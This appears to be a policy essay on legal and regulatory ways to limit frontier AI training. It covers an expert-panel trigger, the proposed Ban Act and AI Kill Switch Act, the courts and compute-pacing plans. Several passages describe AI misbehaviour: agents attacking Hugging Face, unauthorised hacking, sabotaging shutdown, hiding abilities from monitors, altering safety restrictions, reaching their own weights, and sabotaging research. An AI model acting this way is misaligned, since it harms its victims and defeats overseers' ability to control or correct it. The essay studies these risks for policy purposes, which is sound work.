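In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer sound, but advised the government to wait up to two years before regulating. In 1977 Congress authorised the Environmental Protection Agency to control substances that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health, a standard well short of proof. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays, which accounted for about half of American CFC use. Manufacturers could replace the CFCs in aerosols cheaply with pumps or other gases. The ban did not cover refrigerators, which were harder to change.

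The evidence then seemed to weaken. The Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss was about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. A trigger set at a predicted loss of 10% would have been met in 1979 but no longer met in 1982. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. The models had not predicted this because they left out reactions on the surfaces of polar ice clouds. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

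In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the negotiators officially did not consider it, although it probably influenced their governments. They relied on the general theory that CFCs deplete ozone, which an international assessment had endorsed the year before. In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole, and within weeks DuPont, the largest manufacturer, announced that it would stop making them.

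The US acted on ozone depletion ten years before scientists confirmed the cause, and most industrial countries agreed to act a few months before the confirmation. This is a precedent for restricting an activity on the basis of a well-supported theory. Two differences between ozone and AI matter most.

Scientists could test parts of the theory that CFCs deplete ozone without causing the harm it predicted. They measured the reactions in laboratories and used balloons to detect CFCs in the stratosphere. No comparable series of measurements links a larger AI training run to a catastrophe.

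The early ban on CFCs in deodorant also cost little and prevented a good share of the emissions, so under the earlier decision rule, even a modest probability of harm was enough to justify it. Developers facing a limit on frontier training would have no substitute as easy as a pump spray. The closest equivalent of the aerosol ban would be a narrow measure, such as barring training runs by developers who cannot protect their models from theft.

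The Montreal Protocol also has a process for updating its limits in response to new evidence. Expert panels reassess the science at least every four years, and member governments can then tighten the limits on substances already covered without negotiating a new treaty, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot all agree. Four years would be far too long for AI, but scientists could similarly assess the evidence and leave decisions about limits to governments.

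### What a consensus trigger would have to specify

A law that restricted training when experts agreed would first need a panel. Thirty members would be enough for a range of views and few enough to deliberate. More than one institution should appoint them, for example a national academy, the legislature and a foreign partner, so that no single body could choose the outcome. The panel should include AI researchers and specialists in security, biology and forecasting. Employees of frontier companies could give evidence and answer questions but should not vote. Members would need legal access to the companies' unpublished results, because otherwise they would know less than the employees giving evidence.

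Members should give a forecast rather than a policy recommendation. Their answers to "Should the government limit training?" would depend on their values as well as their expectations, and elected officials have a better claim to decide questions of value. A usable question might be "If developers train models with more than 10^27 FLOP in the next two years under present rules, how likely is it that AI will cause an event that kills more than 10,000 people within five years?" Members would then answer again, assuming no such runs take place. The difference between the two answers estimates the most that a limit could reduce the risk.

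The law must also define agreement. If it set the bar at 4%, as in the earlier example, the result from the panel of 30 would depend on that definition.

| Rule | Result for the panel | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict if the median is at least 4% | 5% | Restricted |
| Restrict if the mean is at least 4% | 9.4% | Restricted |
| Restrict if two-thirds of members say at least 4% | 18 of 30, short of 20 | Allowed |
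| Allow only if two-thirds of members say less than 4% | 12 of 30, short of 20 | Restricted |

A two-thirds rule suits a restriction that is hard to reverse, because meeting it shows that the finding does not depend on a few extreme answers. The mean suits a short pause, where a false alarm does less harm. The law could combine them by starting a three-month pause when the mean is above the bar and requiring a two-thirds vote to extend it. Developers would then bear the burden of proof briefly before it returned to those who want the limit.

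Dissent should also have a defined effect. Members who disagree should publish their own probabilities and state what evidence would change their minds, so that researchers know what to test during a pause. A large minority could also trigger a milder measure. For example, if a third of the panel put the risk above the threshold, the regulator might have to inspect the developers' evidence. Similarly, a simple majority of the EU's scientific panel can send an alert without restricting anything.

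### Capture and false precision

Whoever appoints the panel could decide the result. With 18 of 30 members above the bar, replacing two sceptics with two worried members would be enough to restrict training under the two-thirds rule. Companies could influence members with research grants and the promise of later jobs, and campaign groups could offer grants of their own. A leading developer might welcome a finding of danger if the limit stopped its rivals from advancing. Fixed, staggered terms would slow capture of the panel and published finances would make it more visible, but they could not rule it out.

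A numerical threshold also gives panel members a reason to answer strategically. No limit depends on whether a LEAP forecaster says 3% or 5%, but on this panel the difference could stop a training run. A member who favours a limit for other reasons would be tempted to round up, and one who opposes it would be tempted to round down. The law could give more weight to members with a good record on short-term questions, such as the next year's test results, but that record would be weak evidence of how well they judge the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

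Estimates can change a lot even when the underlying theory holds up, as the ozone estimates did when they moved by a factor of more than four in five years. Members could instead choose among broad bands, such as below 1%, 1 to 10% and above 10%. They would then claim less precision, and an honest change of mind from 3% to 5% would no longer switch a restriction on or off. But in the earlier example restriction became worthwhile at 4%, which falls inside the 1 to 10% band, so legislators would have to decide in advance whether that band counts as a reason to restrict training.

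## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and limits set by statute

If a law used a panel's forecast as a trigger, experts would judge the danger. Congress could instead make that judgement itself and write a limit into statute. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed this in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026. Another bill from that summer, the AI Kill Switch Act, would leave the judgement to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who could act only after something had gone wrong. Neither bill has become law.

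### What the Ban Act would forbid

The Ban Act would apply to three kinds of system, and it uses a compute threshold for only one of them.

| Kind of system | How the bill identifies it | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial superintelligence | By its abilities | Permanent ban |
| Systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" | By any one of six traits | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying them |
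| Advanced AI | By training on 10^25 or more operations | Pause, then federal rules |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before the bill itself, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system would qualify if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The first definition seems to have narrowed by the time they introduced the bill. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes it as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Neither wording makes clear whether the comparison is with an average adult or a leading specialist, and some models could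 surpass the average adult long before they surpass the specialist.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes the six precursor traits as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more things an AI system might be able to do: help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. These traits come with a rough definition and a stated measure, but someone else would have to choose the test and the passing score.

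Stan takes the figure of 10^25 operations from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. Crossing the same threshold in the EU leads to notification and testing, but under the Ban Act it would stop development. The figure is also a tenth of the one California uses for disclosure, so the Act pairs a stricter requirement with a lower threshold, the opposite of what Heim and Koessler advise.

Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The company would have to submit plans to the department before development and get final approval before releasing a system publicly. The charter would license the company, and the department could presumably use the plans to object to a particular training run.

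People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason reports that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so a developer could commit a crime without intending to build a banned system.

### Congress's own finding of danger

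The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law, without requiring a test result, incident or vote of experts first, because Congress would already have decided, by passing the bill, that advanced AI was dangerous enough to stop. The sponsors therefore have to present their evidence before Congress votes, and they have to convince legislators and the president.

The sponsors mostly cite expert warnings and recent events. Sanders said when introducing the bill that scientists "have been clear" that AI is an existential threat, and he told reporters that it would be irresponsible to let companies continue if their own leaders admit they are losing control. His first announcement also cited the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill's aim, according to the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban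 Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, is to prevent "machines humans cannot control". The surveys of AI researchers support a weaker claim than Sanders's, since most respondents put the chance of extinction well below 50%.

A legislature can also write such evidence into the law as formal findings. Sanders did this in a March 2026 bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. The draft (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement. Neither document asked for a halt to construction, so the draft used the signatures to support a measure that the signatories had not endorsed. The legislative process would not necessarily catch this, but a panel that answered a precise question about data centres would have avoided it.

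A congressional finding can also lead to a much milder measure. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, states that advancing AI presents "both opportunities and significant risks", and would have the Energy Department set up a programme to evaluate advanced systems. Hawley would respond to the risk by gathering evidence, whereas Sanders and Casar would stop first.

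According to Stan, the pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Both conditions are administrative, so developers would not have to show that training had become safe, and evidence that the danger was smaller than Congress had thought would not end the pause early. An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board would give the department independent scientific and technical advice, but the sponsors' summary gives the board no other role.

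The length of the pause would therefore depend heavily on politics. A president who wanted AI to advance could staff the department quickly and issue weak rules. A Senate that refused to confirm its leaders, or a Congress that refused to fund it, could prolong the pause for years. The Department of Homeland Security took over most of its agencies about three months after President George W. Bush signed the law creating it in 2002, but those agencies already had staff and rules. A department that has to hire AI specialists and write new regulations would probably need one to two years. Without a pause, the largest training runs would grow 25-fold in two years at their recent rate.

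A long pause would also become less effective over time, because developers could still train increasingly capable models using just under 10^25 operations. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, a training run of that size two years from now could match one that uses about 9 × 10^25 operations today.

### Definitions that fit existing models

Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The sponsors' press release said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits. The word "automate" has no qualifier, as Reason points out, so the bill could cover these models even if METR's estimate for Anthropic, a rough doubling in the pace of progress, does not count as "greatly" accelerating research.

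Other traits are nearly as broad. A model that can write a convincing lie for a novelist has some capacity to deceive humans. In a case about biological weapons, the defence could cite the study by Hong and colleagues, the prosecution could cite Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, and each side could find an expert to testify about what counts as "uplift".

Casar's own description suggests that the sponsors want something narrower than removing existing frontier models from use. He said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. That supervision would be unnecessary if every model with such a capability had to be withdrawn. The hardest capability to remove would be speeding up AI research,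 because it depends largely on the programming skill that customers pay for. The sponsors may still have made the bill broad deliberately, to remove existing models. The loss would then be much greater, because it would include products that people rely on now as well as the models that developers would have trained next.

Laws often use terms that only experts can apply, which gives defenders of the bill a fair reply to the complaint that "superintelligence" is imprecise. US drug law, for example, treats a new chemical as illegal if its structure is "substantially similar" to that of a banned drug and it has a similar effect, and chemists regularly disagree in court about which substances qualify. But in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it so, and said that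 this requirement reduced any problem of vagueness. A law that punishes recklessness gives a developer less protection. Chemists can also compare a new substance with a list of banned drugs, whereas there is no agreed example of superintelligence.

A shorter list with measurable limits would answer much of Reason's objection. A day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement. He later said that a "skinny bill" on it would be a priority in the next Congress. According to Reason, the current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. A narrower bill would need to specify how much of the research a model may do, which METR and Anthropic staff have found hard to measure.

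### Whether the ban should be permanent

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a frequent critic of the AI industry. He told the Senate in 2023 that the US needed an AI agency, and he accepts that a temporary pause, even of several years, may be necessary. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the bill because only another act of Congress could lift the ban on superintelligence. He considers a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and thinks it would guarantee that the US falls behind. He also calls the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure AI abilities, and fears that authoritarians could exploit the rules.

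Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute. It would let developers build more general and autonomous systems only if they first demonstrated "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. The burden of proof would be on developers, as under the Ban Act, but those that met the standard could proceed without a new law. Marcus argues that this gives companies an incentive to do the research needed to meet it. A ban that they had no way to satisfy would instead give them a reason to lobby for repeal.

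The practical difference could be small if no developer could meet the standard for decades. The difference still affects how much evidence Congress needs now, because a limit that is easier to lift takes less evidence to justify. Sanders and Casar could add Aguirre's clause and keep nearly all of their bill.

The bill responds to the risk of falling behind by making it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent others from building it. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement, but the bill would start the pause without one. If the Chinese government declined to join, American companies would still bear the burden of the pause, but it would prevent less of the harm.

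The bill also divided people who take the danger seriously. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for confronting superintelligence but wanted "a more measured approach". Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Scholz thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

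### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), said the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". But the bill itself, *AI Kill Switch Act* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), lets the Secretary issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, so proof that a system could cause a catastrophe would not be enough.

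A covered incident is any of four events outside red-teaming or other structured testing:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Behaviour that its developer or operator did not intend kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- A system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

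Only the second of these requires any harm. Read literally, the fourth could cover an agent that deletes a customer's files while trying to fix a program, so the Secretary would have wide discretion over minor events. The exclusion for tests is also unclear. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a lawyer could argue that July's agents were no longer in one when they attacked Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's lawyers could respond by citing the phrase "other structured testing".

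The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. SB 1047 used the same figure, which buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's estimate of the cost. A system is covered only if the company also offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that kept a powerful model entirely for its own research would be exempt, although recursive self-improvement would probably begin in such research. The Secretary could change these definitions by rule every year.

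Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the model down. They would have to report incidents within 15 days of learning of them. The Secretary would also consider requiring a graduated system, in which evidence of a "credible risk" would first lead to milder steps such as slowing the model or disabling one ability.

| | Ban Act | Kill Switch Act |
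|---|---|---|
| What starts the limit | Passage of the law | The Secretary's determination that an incident has occurred |
| What it stops | Development of advanced AI | Operation of an existing system |
| Who must show what | Developers must satisfy the department before release | The government must identify an incident, and the company must then argue for a reversal |
| What ends it | For the pause, a working department with rules; for the ban, a new law | The Secretary's decision or a court ruling |
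| Maximum penalty | 20 years in prison, or the "corporate death penalty" | $20 million a day for defying an order |

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The government would bear the burden of proof at first, but only the government would check whether it had met that burden before the shutdown began. This seems acceptable for a short emergency measure against a misbehaving system, but it would be harder to defend if the shutdown lasted for months. For a company that earned just $500 million a year from its model, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year's revenue.

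Every action the bill lists concerns a system that already exists, so the bill does not restrict systems before they are developed. It would help a government that had waited for stronger evidence, provided that the company still controlled every copy of the weights.

PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9917, in committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in 2026 because models were already carrying out unauthorised hacks (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The Ban Act is S. 5493 in the Senate, and the Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If either bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

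### Whether existing law allows a compute cap

If Congress passes neither bill, a president might tell an agency to cap training compute under an older law. The best candidate is probably the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Biden administration used for the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110. The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. A government lawyer could call a compute cap an allocation of chips, but Congress wrote the Act to help the government obtain what it needs, and a cap would leave chips unused or move them to other work. The president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market.

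The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions during an emergency, but the threat must come largely from abroad and the property must involve a foreign interest. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that even the act's power to "regulate" imports does not include tariffs. Export controls do not cover domestic training either. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used them in June to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models. That order concerned the use of finished models.

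Courts would be sceptical of any of these arguments because of the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a general provision of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. The Court had suspended the agency's plan in 2016, and the plan never took effect.

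The Court's 2021 decision on evictions is an even closer parallel to AI risk. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had banned many evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic under a 1944 law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Court let landlords resume evictions because the law did not clearly grant such broad power, even though the danger of the disease was not in dispute. Similarly, even excellent evidence about AI would not give an agency a power that Congress had not granted it.

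A new statute could solve this problem with one clear sentence, but its wording would have to be precise because courts no longer defer to agencies about what unclear laws mean. Until 2024, under the *Chevron* precedent, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court told them to decide the meaning themselves. Under the Ban Act, a judge would therefore decide what "could lead to" superintelligence means, but would still give considerable respect to the department's technical finding that a particular model had a trait.

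Congress can also expressly give an agency the power to define a term, as the Kill Switch Act does for the systems and companies it covers. The bill is less clear about what the Secretary can order. It allows orders for "action proportionate" to an incident, which "may include" the listed steps, and a Secretary might claim that this covers the company's next training run. A judge deciding independently would probably disagree, since all the listed steps concern the system involved in the incident.

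### The evidence a court would require

Congress needs very little evidence to defend an ordinary economic law in court. The Supreme Court wrote in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that a legislature's choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". A company that challenged the Ban Act's pause only on the ground that the danger was unproven would almost certainly lose. The same argument would be much stronger against an identical pause imposed by an agency through regulation. The difference makes some sense, because members of Congress answer to voters and have to assemble a majority, but it means that a weakly supported limit is safest in court when Congress writes it directly into law.

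An agency's rule must not be "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect its findings to its choice. The agency had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without considering a rule that required airbags alone, and the Court found the repeal arbitrary. The same standard would therefore apply to an agency that lifted a compute cap.

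The agency would not need to prove that a catastrophe was likely. In a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, the Supreme Court overturned a strict workplace limit because the government had not first shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. The lead opinion required the government to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed. It suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. A 4% chance of catastrophe could easily count as significant, but the agency would have difficulty showing that the chance was really that high. If it gave the 30 experts in the earlier example equal weight, it could point to the 18 who put the risk at 5% or more, but the developers would object that these estimates were opinions rather than measurements.

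A statute's wording can lower this burden. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in petrol, although the health evidence was uncertain, because the Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to act on emissions that "will endanger" the public. The judges reasoned that a danger can exist before any harm occurs. The Supreme Court has also said that courts should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

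Congress can raise the burden too. The Environmental Protection Agency spent about ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, which it issued in 1989. An appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991 because the law required the agency to choose the least burdensome measure that was adequate, and the agency had not properly assessed the alternatives. Asbestos had already killed many thousands of people by then. Congress removed the requirement in 2016, and the agency banned the main remaining type of asbestos in 2024.

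A developer challenging a compute cap would probably also focus on alternatives. The agency would need to explain why testing, better security or controls on release could not deal with the danger at lower cost. It would also have to justify the threshold it chose. Judges usually accept that a line has to be drawn somewhere, but the developer would cite Sara Hooker's criticism that existing thresholds lack a clear scientific basis early in the lawsuit. The agency could respond with capability tests on models just above and below the threshold, forecasts of what larger runs would add, evidence that safeguards had failed, and an estimate of the cap's costs.

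Much of the best evidence belongs to AI companies. An agency must generally let the public comment on the important data behind a rule, so a court could strike down a cap based on undisclosed results like those Anthropic removed from METR's report. The agency could publish summaries and give judges the full results under seal. It would also need to update the record, because a cap based on evidence from last year's models would be easy to challenge.

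### Free speech claims

Developers could argue that a limit on training violates the First Amendment. Several appeals courts have held that computer code can be protected speech, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Companies could compare compute to ink, since they need it to produce text. The government would reply that it was regulating what a model can do, such as breaking into a network, and that the limit applied regardless of any opinions in the model's output. The law on AI output is unsettled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's words were speech.

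A court that took the claim seriously would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, the test for laws that burden speech without aiming at its content. The government must show that the law serves an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that this test applied and upheld a law that forced TikTok to cut its ties with its Chinese owner or close in the US. The Court deferred to Congress's prediction that China could misuse the app's data, without requiring proof that China had done so.

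That precedent would help Congress defend a compute cap, but the Ban Act's threshold of 10^25 operations would be vulnerable because it covers many models that have shown no dangerous ability. A court might also apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, to the precursor trait of deceiving humans, because officials would have to judge whether a model's statements were true to decide whether it had deceived someone.

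## Proposals to slow US frontier development

The Ban Act would stop advanced AI development until a new department was ready to regulate it. Several other proposals from 2026 would let US companies keep building more capable models, but more slowly. Supporters call this "pacing", a term employees of frontier companies used in their July letter. The most detailed plans come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress, and from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The two disagree about whether the government should limit the resources used for research or judge how safe each new model is.

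### Four options for slowing down

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes four options for slowing US frontier development. Lifland and colleagues drew them up for the AI Futures Project in about a week and call them tentative. A government could start with the easiest option and work towards the harder ones.

The easiest proposal to carry out is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for customers. Lifland and colleagues think this would need almost no preparation, but they see it as a stopgap.

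The second option sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to separate safety research from capability research, because safety research can also make models more capable. They would therefore check only that the company had published the code and results of its safety work, with few exceptions. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would have to share it with competitors.

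The third option limits which models may help with AI research. A company might be allowed to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, although it could still sell newer ones. At the recent growth rate of the time horizons METR measures, a nine-month-old model would have less than a fifth of the newest model's horizon. The limit would also delay when a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. Lifland and colleagues would adopt either this limit or the minimum shares, but not both.

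The fourth option is a ceiling on each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, for example less than 1% existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) per month. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best system in principle because companies could choose how to meet the ceiling, for instance by agreeing to use safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient. However, it would take the most preparation, and because it would depend on subjective estimates, an incompetent or malicious government could do more damage with it.

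A risk ceiling of 1% a month is fairly high. A company that stayed at it for a year would run a risk of 1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%, and for three such companies the combined risk would be about 30%. In the earlier example, a 4% chance of a much smaller loss was enough to justify restricting training. A government that adopted this ceiling would presumably want to lower it soon.

### A cap on capabilities research

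In November the AI Futures Project developed the second option into a more specific plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Each company would first log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would verify the figures. Each company would then limit capabilities research to 15% of its compute. Capabilities research covers training more capable models, experiments on algorithms and data, and any AI agents that help with either.

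Their illustrative company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research. The rest is idle or used to monitor for misuse. Under the cap, most of the compute taken from capabilities research would go to serving customers.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI research by AI itself, by about a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of these proposals, assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months, or quadruples every year. Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% then sets research compute back by

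log₄(64 / 15) ≈ 1.05 years

The company would do research with the computing power it would otherwise have used a year earlier. It would start with today's models, so the delay would be shorter for abilities it was about to reach and would approach a year for more distant ones.

The calculation also shows that a fixed percentage cap produces only one delay of about a year, however long the cap lasts, because total compute keeps growing. A second year of delay would require lowering the cap to just under 4%. Larsen and Dean think one year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to put a more durable policy in place.

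There is some evidence that a limit on research compute would slow a company down. METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy them more compute for experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. The argument uses a model in which

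research speed ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

On these figures, a cut from 64% to 15% would nearly halve the speed of research even if labour stayed the same. The effect would be larger in practice, because the company's AI researchers would need some of the same compute.

The cap would start on a set date rather than in response to a finding, so its supporters would have to convince a government of the danger beforehand. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, prefers a conditional version. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company exceeded one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as new applications. Companies would avoid a slowdown if automated research turned out to be less powerful than expected, but the government would have to rely on measurements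 as rough as METR's.

### Amodei's principles for legislation

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely if they slow down enough. He proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier.

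Amodei's proposal goes well beyond his June essay, which would have let the government block only a model's release. Under the new wording, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the government could also block a frontier model's training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model, so officials would have some evidence before a run started, though the developer would have produced it. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

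The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei also wants the government to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability unless their safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could set stricter rules (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and also supports Amodei's view that companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they complied with the law.

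The table sets out the evidence or event that would change each measure.

| Measure | What would start or tighten it | What would loosen or lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Signs that catastrophic abilities are near | Rules that allow training to resume |
| Minimum compute shares | Government measurements of faster progress | Measurements of slower progress |
| Nine-month limit on research models | Completion of a new model | The passage of nine months |
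| Risk ceiling | An outside estimate above 1% a month | A strong safety case |
| 15% cap | A date, January 2027 | A more durable policy |
| 60–90-day wait | A significantly more capable model | The end of the period, unless an agency extends it |
| Limits tied to safety progress | A model reaching a set level of ability | Matching improvements in safety and security |

Only the risk ceiling and the limits tied to safety progress depend directly on evidence that a model has become safer. Under the 15% cap, a company that made a breakthrough in safety research could not train its next model any faster.

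### What Anthropic has done itself

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. It has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

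Anthropic delayed because it had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time. According to Amodei, no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. The decision is close to the rule discussed earlier, under which a developer has to show that it can protect its last model before training a better one, except that Anthropic set the standard itself and will decide whether it has met it.

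Outsiders can do little to check how much the company gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pre-training and turned to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false public claim on this scale would probably bring out a whistleblower. The audited compute figures that Larsen and Dean propose would be more reliable evidence, since they would show whether the compute had gone to other capabilities research.

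Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers even the 60-to-90-day wait inadequate and thinks Anthropic should stop on its own. He calculates that the 14-day wait would add 84 days (6 × 14) if six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a loss of control. This calculation assumes no progress during each wait.

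### How much time each measure would buy

The AI Futures Project has modelled the effect of these measures on its own forecasts.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities research | About a year until the intelligence explosion | Starts in January 2027 |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model |
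| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same milestones | Applies until the end of the takeoff |
| Six-week delay in pre-training | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Other research continues |

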